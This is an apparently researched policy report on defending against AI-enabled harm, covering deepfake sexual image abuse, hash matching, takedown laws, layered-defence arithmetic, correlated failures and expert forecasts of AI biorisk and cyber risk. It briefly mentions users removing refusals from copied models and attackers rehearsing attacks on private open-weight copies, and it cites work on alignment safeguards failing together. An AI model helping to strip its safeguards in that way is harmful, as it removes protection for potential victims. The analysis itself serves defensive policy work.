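Sites that distribute models can delete those made for abuse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found that 33,804 (about 15%) were add-ons designed to imitate a real person. Civitai later banned deepfakes of real people, but users kept their copies and reportedly moved about 5,000 of the models to another large site.

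Most of the 33,804 add-ons did not reappear there, even if all 5,000 came from that group. They may have become harder to find, or people may have moved them to places where nobody counted. Nobody has measured whether fewer people made abusive images as a result.

App stores can similarly remove "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. This probably stops some people who would have tried the app out of curiosity, but the operator can offer the same service through a website.

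Card companies and advertisers can refuse to do business with such sites, and money is one of the main motives for people who make and sell these images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews earlier research and finds that cutting off money has deterred harmful online content in general only to a limited extent. Sites have switched to cryptocurrency, less scrupulous advertising networks or payments made elsewhere. Cutting off money also doesn't affect someone who makes images at home with a free model, because no payments are involved.

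### What happened when a large site closed

The same researchers studied a stronger intervention. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for faked sexual images, closed permanently after a company it depended on withdrew its service.

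Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each section with faked images, they estimated what would have happened without the two events by combining the activity of other sexual content on the same site to match the section's earlier activity as closely as possible. They then repeated the calculation for sections that the events should not have affected, to see whether equally large departures from the estimate were common.

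| Site and measure | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Rank of the departure |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, posts of faked images | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, newly active contributors | 111 more | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, posts labelled AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, newly active contributors of those posts | 11 more | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, posts labelled as fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
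| Site B, posts labelled as celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
| Anonymous forum, posts on a request board | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |

The difference on Site A totalled about 17,000 posts over the 23 weeks after the vote. On the anonymous forum, 86.1% of 1,000 sampled opening posts were requests for faked sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as partners, colleagues and classmates. The researchers found no evidence that any of the three sites was taking images down.

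The study is good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure made it rise. Site A's increase began in mid-March, before either event, perhaps because users expected the law or because British online safety rules were taking effect. The anonymous forum was offline for 11 days in April. Image generators were also improving and spreading, which could have made faked images increase faster than other sexual content even without the law or the closure. The study can't separate the law's effect from the closure's, and its data end more than seven months before platforms had to obey the law's removal rule.

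The pattern has precedents. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for deepfakes. In research on other banned communities, some bans reduced activity on the site that imposed them, while others mainly sent people elsewhere.

### Recognising known and new images

A website can use digital fingerprints, also called hashes, to block an image that somebody has already identified. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and records a 1 for each square lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. A resized copy gives almost the same 64 digits, while two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of them. The site can reject an upload whose digits differ from a listed fingerprint in only a few places, and it doesn't need to store the original image.

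The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025 (IWF's *Annual Report 2025*). In November 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, extended fingerprint matching to more services, including pornography sites, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The list's size measures the work done, but a better measure of its value would be how many uploads it blocked and how often the same people then posted the images elsewhere.

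Fingerprints work because people share the same images repeatedly. A newly generated image matches nothing on the list, so the first upload gets through. Once an analyst has found it, sites can block further copies, but by then its maker may have produced a hundred others. Matching is much better at limiting the spread of one image than the supply of new ones.

Classifiers can detect some new abusive images because they learn from labelled examples to estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive. False alarms are a problem because most uploads are innocent. A classifier also can't determine from a nude image of an adult whether that person consented. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of detecting image abuse comparatively mature and see standards and adoption as the main barriers. If they are right, persuading more sites to use existing tools may help more than slightly improving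 classifiers.

None of these tools can examine an image that never leaves its maker's computer.

### The 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Take It Down Act have had to give victims a way to request an image's removal. Platforms must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

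A 2024 audit of X shows why such a duty might help. The researchers reported some images as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. X promptly removed images they reported as copyright violations, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). X could evidently act quickly, and US copyright law gave it a strong reason to. The new law gives platforms a similar reason to act on intimate images.

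The only evidence on the new rule so far is enforcement activity. The FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies before the deadline and opened a website for complaints. It then warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools, because they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The FTC told them the letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced the arrest of two people for violating the Act (Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026)). In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)).

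None of this shows what share of images came down within 48 hours, or how many returned. A regulator could find out by following a random sample of requests for several months. The law firm Orrick notes that the Act requires "reasonable efforts" to find copies but doesn't make clear what those are. A slightly altered copy may not count as identical under the Act, although a good fingerprint would match it.

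Two days can also be too long, because most of a victim's classmates may see a fake image on the first afternoon it goes round their school. Removal may still keep the image out of search results and away from strangers and future employers, but it can't delete the copies on classmates' phones or make classmates forget what they saw.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also imposes a 48-hour duty, which covers copies of a reported image, and lets courts order the deletion of intimate images. The government may create a secure list of fingerprints so that platforms can block these images at upload (UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026)).

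### Laws against the tools

The British law also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. This includes programs, electronic information and services, so a model that somebody has retrained for this purpose should count. A general image model that nobody has adapted probably wouldn't, even if it could produce such images.

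This is one of the few measures that apply to a private copy. If police seized a computer for another reason, they could prosecute its owner for having the tool without linking the tool to particular images. But they need a reason to search, and a careful offender may never give them one. As of late August 2026, the government's legislation website still listed the offence as not in force, so there were no convictions under it to judge its effect by.

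Supplying such a tool is easier to detect, because suppliers need customers to find them. An internet company that unknowingly stores one does not commit the offence if it removes the tool promptly after finding out. But suppliers can move abroad, and AI-generated images of child abuse are not yet illegal in every EU country.

Laws against nudify tools are harder to draft because similar software has lawful uses. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick strongly disapproves of such apps but thinks the law is so broad that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. If the court agrees, the state will have to write a narrower ban, which may leave more tools legal.

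### Support for victims

Report Remove, run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in Britain ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked. In 2025 it received 1,894 submissions and acted on 1,175, or about 62%, according to the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. Some of the remaining submissions may have involved images that don't meet the legal definition of abuse, so they are not necessarily failures.

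Children sent 420 reports of images they believed to be faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software. By the end of June, the service receiving the reports had confirmed and acted on 268 reports of suspected fakes (ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*). The increase could mean that abuse is rising or that more children know where to get help.

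These figures also don't measure how quickly the images disappeared or how the children fared afterwards. Support may help children even when removal fails. For example, a teenager blackmailed with a fake image may be less likely to pay after talking to a counsellor.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The case gives some reason to think that extra obstacles deter casual users and that removing an image limits its spread, though nobody has measured how much harm either prevents. Deterring casual users is especially valuable here because they can do serious harm with little effort. If 1,000 people would each make a fake image of one classmate, and removing the easiest apps stops 900 of them, up to 900 victims are spared.

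Suppose 1,000 people consider making a biological weapon, but only five have the skill and persistence to succeed. Deterring the 900 least determined might not stop any of those five. A measure that deters most people can therefore be well worth having against image abuse but do very little to prevent a rare catastrophe.

Defenders also get far more practice with image abuse than with catastrophic attacks. They handle thousands of cases a year, so they can learn from failures and protect later victims, or even keep more people from seeing images of the same victim. After a catastrophic attack, most of the people a better defence would have saved may already be dead.

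In other ways, image abuse is unusually hard for later defences to stop. An offender can do everything on one computer, whereas someone making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. So although website closures have not reduced faked images, that is weak evidence about whether checks on DNA orders would stop an attacker.

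## How the value of one defence depends on the others

Removing fake sexual images quickly is worth little if hardly anyone can make them, but becomes much more valuable as more people can. The value of most later defences similarly depends on how many attacks get past the earlier ones. A government deciding where to spend its next million therefore has to look at the defences together.

One way to do so is to calculate the expected loss, the average loss per year over many years:

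expected loss = attempts × share not prevented × average loss per attempt that gets through

The average loss depends mainly on how often defenders detect an attack in time for a response to help.

### An invented example

Suppose criminals make 10 attempts a year, and each would cause a loss of 100 if nobody intervened. Prevention stops half of them, so 5 get through. Defenders detect 40% of those in time, and their response cuts the loss by 70%, to 30. They detect the rest late and cut the loss by only 20%, to 80. The average loss per attempt that gets through is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60, so the expected loss is 5 × 60 = 300 a year.

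The defenders can afford one of two improvements, which cost the same. They can raise the share of attempts they prevent by 10 percentage points or the share they detect in time by 20 points. The table shows the result of each choice before and after someone copies the model, assuming that copying cuts the share prevented from 50% to 10%. All the numbers are invented.

| | Loss with no improvement | Loss with better prevention | Loss with better detection |
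|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 300 | 240 (saves 60) | 250 (saves 50) |
| After copying | 540 | 480 (saves 60) | 450 (saves 90) |

Copying changes the better purchase from improved prevention to improved detection. Ten more points of prevention stop one attempt a year with or without copying, which saves 60. Improved detection reduces the average loss from each attempt that gets through by 10. Copying raises the number of those attempts from 5 to 9 a year, so the saving from improved detection rises from 50 to 90.

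Keeping the weights private is still worth far more than either improvement, because copying raises the expected loss by 240 a year. Delaying copying by even six months would save about 120. Better detection reduces the damage from copying from 240 to 200 a year, so most of the reason to avoid copying remains. The example therefore supports both withholding a dangerous model and spending on detection once the model is out.

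The reversal also depends on detection keeping up with the extra attacks. Software that checks every order can probably catch the same share of nine attacks as of five. But if a few investigators have time to catch only two attacks a year, the loss after copying is 2 × 30 + 7 × 80 = 620. Hiring enough people to catch a third attack would save 50, while preventing one attack would save 80, because the investigators would have had no time for it. Prevention is then the better choice both before and after copying.

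### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a similar model for the worst possible outcome. A threat has to get past three layers of defence to cause extinction. Prevention can stop a catastrophe from happening, response can stop it from becoming global, and resilience, in a narrower sense than usual, lets enough people survive and recover. The chance of extinction is:

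p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If better prevention halves c, p also halves, to (c ÷ 2) × g × e. Halving g or e has the same effect. The researchers therefore suggest comparing how many times a given budget could halve each chance.

Comparing cuts in percentage points can give a different answer. Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, so p is 1%. Cutting c by five points lowers p to 0.75%, cutting g by five points lowers it to 0.9%, and cutting e by five points lowers it to 0.5%. The same cut lowers p most when it is made to the smallest chance of failure, because it removes a larger share of that chance.

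The same reasoning explains the reversal in the invented example. Better prevention reduces the share of attempts that get through by one fifth before copying (from 50% to 40%), but by only one ninth afterwards (from 90% to 80%). Better detection cuts the average loss by one sixth in both cases (from 60 to 50).

A layer that almost always fails is usually hard to improve by this measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. People might deflect it or store enough food to survive it, but once it hits, they can do little to keep the catastrophe from becoming global, so they should spend on deflection and food. Some controls on AI are similarly hard to improve once a model has been copied. Halving a 90% failure rate means stopping 55% of attempts instead of 10%, and a developer can hardly do that through refusals that users can remove.

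Improvements to any one layer tend to get more expensive as more are made, so a large budget should usually cover all three layers. A small budget may run out before spending on a second layer becomes better value than spending more on the first. A town's water company might therefore do better to spend its money on reliable offline backups than to spread it across all three layers.

The model covers a single outcome, but AI-enabled harm ranges from a stolen password to an epidemic. Expected loss can cover that whole range, but it does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones. A harm that costs 300 every year has the same expected annual loss as one that costs 300,000 once in a thousand years, yet a government may reasonably pay more to avoid the second.

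The multiplication is correct as long as each chance is calculated given that the earlier defences have failed. For example, g must be the chance that response fails after prevention has failed. People go wrong when they test each defence separately and multiply the results, because whatever defeated the first defence may also have weakened the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such interactions when they compare the layers.

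### Defences that fail together

Suppose two defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks (10% of 10%) get past both. If the second defence misses exactly the attacks that the first misses, 10% get past both and the second adds nothing. Testing each defence separately would show a 10% miss rate in either situation.

Most real pairs of defences probably lie in between. Suppose a network failure disables both defences during 5% of attacks, and their other failures are independent. Both then fail in about 5.3% of attacks. Repairing every other weakness in one of the defences would reduce that figure only to 5%, while removing the shared dependence on the network would reduce it to about 0.3%.

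Nuclear engineers have long studied such common-cause failures. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, counts a set of failures as common-cause only if the components share a cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes them all to that cause. In a hospital, the cause might be a faulty security update, and the coupling mechanism might be a rule that every machine installs updates on the same night. The hospital can't stop its supplier from making mistakes, but it can weaken the coupling by updating a few machines first. When the NRC assesses a problem at a nuclear plant, an increased chance of common-cause failure often accounts for much of the problem's seriousness.

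Adding defences doesn't necessarily help, because they may all fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide. Dung and Mai study techniques for making AI systems behave safely, and tentatively conclude that many of them could fail under the same conditions. The same arithmetic applies to defences against people who misuse AI.

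A less reliable defence can therefore be the better addition if its failures overlap less with those of the existing defence. Suppose a company's existing defence misses 10% of attacks. Adding a similar product that misses only 5%, all of them attacks that the first defence also misses, would let 5% through. Adding a very different product that misses 30%, independently of the first, would let only 3% through. Dung and Mai likewise argue that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances over more reliable ones that fail in the same circumstances.

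AI may make independent defences harder to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers what happens when companies use AI models to write software, defend it and test it. Similar models tend to overlook the same flaws, so the models that defend and test the software may miss a flaw that the model writing it also missed. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A hospital that buys monitoring from one firm and security testing from another may get less added protection than it expects if both products run on the same model. If that model is open-weight, an attacker can also practise against a private copy until an attack works.

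### Attackers who choose their route

Multiplying failure rates makes sense for barriers that an attacker has to pass one after another. When there are several routes, the attacker needs only one to be open. Suppose 80% of DNA suppliers screened their orders perfectly and the rest didn't screen at all. A customer who chose a supplier at random would be screened 80% of the time, but an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never be.

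Security planners have often estimated the risk of terrorism by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, questioned whether this formula could direct money to the right defences. The chance of an attack is a particular problem because it depends on what the attacker knows.

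Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate this with an attacker who can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprotected target. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from a successful attack of that kind to 100,000, or protect partly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000.

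Under a standard analysis, the attacker chooses plan B because it has the best chance of success, so defenders should protect only against that plan. But an attacker who can find out in advance whether plan B would work has a 60% chance of learning that it would, and then uses it. Otherwise, the attacker switches to plan A, which still has a 30% chance of success.

- Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
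- Protecting partly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

If the attacker could learn only a little more about each plan, B would remain the attacker's better choice, and protecting only against B would be right. Because the defender usually doesn't know how much the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the least bad worst case. By their numbers, partial protection against both plans leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths. Protecting only against B can leave 342,000 expected deaths if the attacker can research both plans fully and prefers A whenever both would work.

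This deliberately simple example doesn't prove that spreading protection is always better, but it does suggest caution about defences chosen to fit one predicted attack. A private copy of a model could make such research easier, and the developer wouldn't see the questions asked of it.

Attackers' knowledge can also help the defender. In the same example, an attacker who can research both plans finds 28% of the time that neither would work, and gives up. Strong defences may therefore reduce the number of attempts if attackers know about them, although publishing details of weak defences would increase it. In the earlier example, better detection cut the expected loss from 300 to 250. If it also discouraged two of the ten attempts, the loss would fall to 200, so an estimate that ignored deterrence would miss half the benefit.

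### Measures that affect several defences

Bernardi and colleagues note that a single measure can act at more than one point. An identity check at a hosted provider may discourage some criminals from signing up and help investigators recognise others sooner. In the invented example before copying, suppose the check raises prevention by 5 points and timely detection by 10. The first change alone would save 30 and the second alone 25. Together they save 52.5 rather than 55, because the check prevents some of the attacks that better detection would have caught.

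Someone who counted the check only as prevention would credit it with 30 and might reject it as too expensive. But using one measure for two purposes also means that both can fail for the same reason, since a criminal with a stolen account gets past both parts of the check.

Improving one defence can also weaken another. If a provider becomes much stricter, some attackers may switch to a private copy, where the provider can't see them. Suppose the stricter rules raise prevention from 50% to 60% but timely detection falls from 40% to 10%. Four attacks now get through, with an average loss of 75 each, so the expected loss is still 300 and the rules have inconvenienced honest customers without reducing it. If timely detection fell any further, the stricter rules would increase the expected loss.

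Outbreaks can create a similar conflict. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that restrictions on movement during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment.

### Does good recovery weaken prevention?

Some people worry that a society that becomes good at recovering from attacks will stop trying to prevent them. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since 1972, when Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* distinguished two ways to reduce a risk without buying insurance. They are self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller. A secure login system is mostly self-protection, while backups are self-insurance.

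Preventing attacks and limiting the damage they do can compete for money. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost £1 million. A better login system costs £20,000 a year and halves that chance, which saves an average of £50,000 a year. If the company already has backups that would cut the loss to £250,000, the login system saves only £12,500 a year and is no longer worth buying.

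If the company bears the whole loss, that decision is sensible. It becomes a problem when other people, such as patients whose records the criminals publish, bear part of the loss. The objection is harder to apply to AI developers. They pay for little of the damage from copied models, so better recovery in hospitals hardly changes their costs. The greater danger may be that a government confident about recovery will demand less care from developers.

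Insurance can weaken the incentive further or restore it. If an insurer covered the original £1 million risk for a fixed £100,000 a year, the company would gain nothing from the login system. But if the insurer noticed the improvement and cut the premium to £50,000, the company would save the full £50,000. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) summarises Ehrlich and Becker's finding that buying insurance tends to replace self-insurance but can go together with self-protection.

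In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply the distinction to whole countries. They imagine an island whose people can build dikes to make floods rarer and store food to make them less harmful. Suppose the islanders want 1,000 pounds of extra food in every flood year.

| Dikes | How often it floods | Food to set aside in each dry year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every 2 years | 1,000 pounds |
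| 6 feet | Every 6 years | 200 pounds |
| 15 feet | Every 11 years | 100 pounds |

The dikes make the food reserve cheaper, so prevention supports preparedness. Problems arise when separate agencies manage the two and don't share information. If the reserve fully makes up for a flood, people are equally well off in wet and dry years, so the dike agency sees no benefit in making floods rarer. The only remaining benefit is a cheaper reserve, and that saving falls in the other agency's budget. In the model, the dike agency then builds nothing. If it takes the saving into account, the country generally pays for both dikes and a reserve. In some versions of the model, the country even stores more food when it builds higher dikes, because each pound of food costs less to store.

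An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it judged controls on models only by the number of attacks they prevented, because it would overlook what hospitals and water companies saved on preparation. A health department could also undervalue its stockpile if it ignored the attackers who gave up because the stockpile would limit the damage from an outbreak.

The extreme result, in which prevention disappears, holds only if the country can make up for the whole loss. That may be nearly possible for lost harvests or encrypted files, but not for deaths. The economists Cook and Graham observe that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that markets value properly, and that irreplaceable goods need a separate theory. Better recovery is therefore less likely to justify cutting prevention against a deliberate epidemic than against ransomware.

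## Why no estimate ranks the defences

An expected-loss calculation can compare any two defences if its inputs can be estimated, but there is little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against AI-enabled harm. Many are new, and few have been systematically evaluated. The case for them rests mostly on older uses, such as stockpiles against natural epidemics and backups against ordinary hackers. Researchers also know too little about which AI risks are most likely or most serious, which makes it hard to decide what to test first.

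As of December 2026, no published study appears to use measured results to compare prevention, detection, preparedness and response on one scale. The closest attempts rely on experts' guesses for their most important numbers.

### What experts expect in biology

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, then revised their estimates under different assumptions about AI and safeguards.

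| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

If these figures are right, the measures in the last row remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. For an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, this reduction would save 850 lives a year on average.

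The 0.4% applies to a package of measures, so it doesn't show whether the model safeguards or the DNA checks contribute more. The package also requires developers to keep the weights of leading models closed, so the figure doesn't apply once a dangerous model's weights are public. The package includes nothing that acts after an outbreak begins, such as disease monitoring, respirators or vaccines.

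The participants also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

A later experiment tested forecasts about practical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the results with predictions from 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

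| | Completed all three tasks with the internet alone | With the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that people who know the subject well can overestimate the effect of AI several times over. It used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much today's stronger models would help.

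The same 77 people disagreed far more about the risk of an outbreak. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. A defence that halved the risk would therefore be worth 200 times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The two surveys' results are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert thought the risk would reach 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so by the second survey, yet the median estimate there was still 0.3%. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because different people took part and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But the gap is a reason to doubt that people will judge a risk as they predicted they would once an imagined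 condition comes true.

### Models of cyberattacks

Researchers have more data for estimating the damage from cyberattacks than from deliberate epidemics, because cyberattacks are more common. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The project came from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

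The researchers invited 43 security experts to estimate how each number in one model, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies, would change as AI improved on two hacking tests. Nine took part, and each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight models, the researchers used an AI model that played five different experts.

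In seven of the nine models, the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. It lowered the expected damage from espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this was partly a side effect of how the simulated experts gave their ranges.

The human and simulated experts agreed fairly closely on the chance that each step of a ransomware attack would succeed, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these estimates together, so the gaps compound. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another's, their total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

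These models can't compare defences because they assume that defenders don't respond to AI and that attackers can get unrestricted access to it. Better defences and controls on models therefore don't change their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to add both, and warns against using the current numbers for decisions. Murray and colleagues designed the method for biological weapons and other risks too, but have mainly applied it to cyberattacks.

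A later model comes closer to a single scale. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that a leading AI model available to the public through an online service adds $67.9 billion to that cost. About 73% of the increase comes from common attacks such as phishing.

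If defenders also used AI and offset 75% of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The model also multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how a developer releases its AI. This factor is 1 for public access through a service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

A government could use these two adjustments to compare controls on access with better defences. Halving the access factor would save about $34 billion a year, while the 75% offset would save about $37 billion. But Anterola and colleagues chose the access factors themselves, and their view that defenders already use AI well against common attacks is also a judgement. The comparison therefore illustrates the calculation but can't establish which measure is better.

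For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to give any figure. Most tests of AI measure knowledge useful in the early stages of an attack, and there is no agreed test for the later stages, where the consequences are greatest.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

Insurers sometimes have to estimate losses from events that have never happened. For a terrorism insurance programme, the US government asked them what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind. The insurers could answer because they knew which buildings and workers they covered nearby.

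*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The organisers would publish the results and repeat the process with another scenario. Over time, people would have at least considered some events that nobody had previously imagined.

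The scenarios would also show where a different action could have prevented the loss, which might help compare defences. For example, underwriters might give a scenario a 0.1% annual chance and a cost of £50 billion, an expected loss of £50 million a year. If they thought offline backups would cut the cost to £20 billion, the backups would reduce that expected loss by £30 million a year.

The probability of such an attack is much harder to estimate than its cost. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked only for their losses, and a list of insured buildings can't show how likely an attack is. Vivid scenarios can also mislead people, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as written. Carpenter and colleagues instead expect writing out the steps to restrain excessive pessimism. Their process could show which assumptions cause disagreement,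 but it can't include scenarios that nobody thinks of.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) includes society's resilience in decisions about releasing models but does not quantify it. They wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai. Under the framework, developers should consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how resilient society is. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three factors create more risk than society can absorb.

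By this reasoning, the same model could be too dangerous today but acceptable after hospitals and DNA suppliers improve their defences. The framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment", with no separate test for each factor. A developer that has spent heavily on a model may find it easy to conclude that society is ready. The developer would also have to decide which countries' resilience counts.

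### Why the numbers are missing

A government can rarely learn much about defences against catastrophes by waiting to see whether one happens. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of 20 years without one is about 82%. If a new defence halves the annual risk, that chance rises only to about 90%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the defence worked.

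Common attacks provide more data, but nobody knows how many are attempted, because attackers seldom disclose failed attempts. If break-ins at a region's hospitals fall from 40 one year to 20 the next, the hospitals' new security software may have stopped half the attacks, or the criminals may have switched to schools.

Counts of blocked attacks can understate what a defence achieves, because some successes leave no record. A person who decides not to order dangerous DNA because the supplier checks customers' identities never appears in the supplier's files. An engineer who repairs a flaw usually can't find out whether anyone would have used it.

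Isolating AI's contribution to an attack requires a comparison group, which real attacks don't have. In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of novices with AI succeeded, and about as many succeeded without it. Someone who saw only the group with AI might have credited AI for its successes.

Attackers also change their methods in response to defences. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files and threaten to publish copies, but now it increasingly steals files without encrypting them. Backups don't undo a theft, so a study of Cl0p's earlier attacks could overstate how much backups would help against the group now.

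Secrecy makes these problems worse. For example, there may be no public figures on how often people defeat identity checks. Some secrecy is sensible. A list of the DNA suppliers that failed a covert test would help honest customers avoid them, but it would also show attackers where to order. A testing agency could publish the average score and send each supplier its own score.

Different harms also have no common unit. Anterola and colleagues measure biological attacks in casualties and cyberattacks in dollars. Economists' values for a life can convert one into the other, but people may reasonably disagree about those values. For example, one measure might prevent 50 deaths a year, while another prevents $400 million of damage. The first is worth less than the second if a government values a life at $5 million, but more at $10 million. It is harder still to put a dollar value on the harm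 to a child whose classmates share a faked sexual image.

Even a correct ranking could go out of date. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs give more people a reason to acquire an AI capability. Restrictions on access then have to hold back more people, so an estimate of the restrictions' value may be wrong a year later.

The cheapest defence can also depend on how far ahead a government plans. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats prevention as a lasting investment and detection as a running cost that has to rise as attackers improve. Suppose a hospital can permanently remove a risky internet connection for £300,000 or monitor it for £50,000 a year, and both work equally well. At a constant price, monitoring takes six years to cost as much as removal. If its price rises by 20% a year, the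 total passes £300,000 in the fifth year.

### What researchers know about natural hazards

People who study floods and earthquakes have fewer of these problems. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated in 2009 that each dollar the US government spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. They also found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, which gives politicians a reason to spend too little on it.

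The US National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that advises on construction, compared several kinds of protection in 2019.

| Measure | Estimated saving per $1 spent |
|---|---|
| Adopting up-to-date building codes | $11 |
| Federal grants to reduce damage from disasters | $6 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $4 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | $4 |

The grants saved about $7 per dollar spent against river floods but $3 against earthquakes. To see how such a ratio is calculated, suppose a house has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would cause $100,000 of damage, which averages $2,000 a year. Raising the house costs $25,000 and prevents the damage for 50 years. That saves $100,000, or $4 per dollar spent, before discounting the benefits that come decades later.

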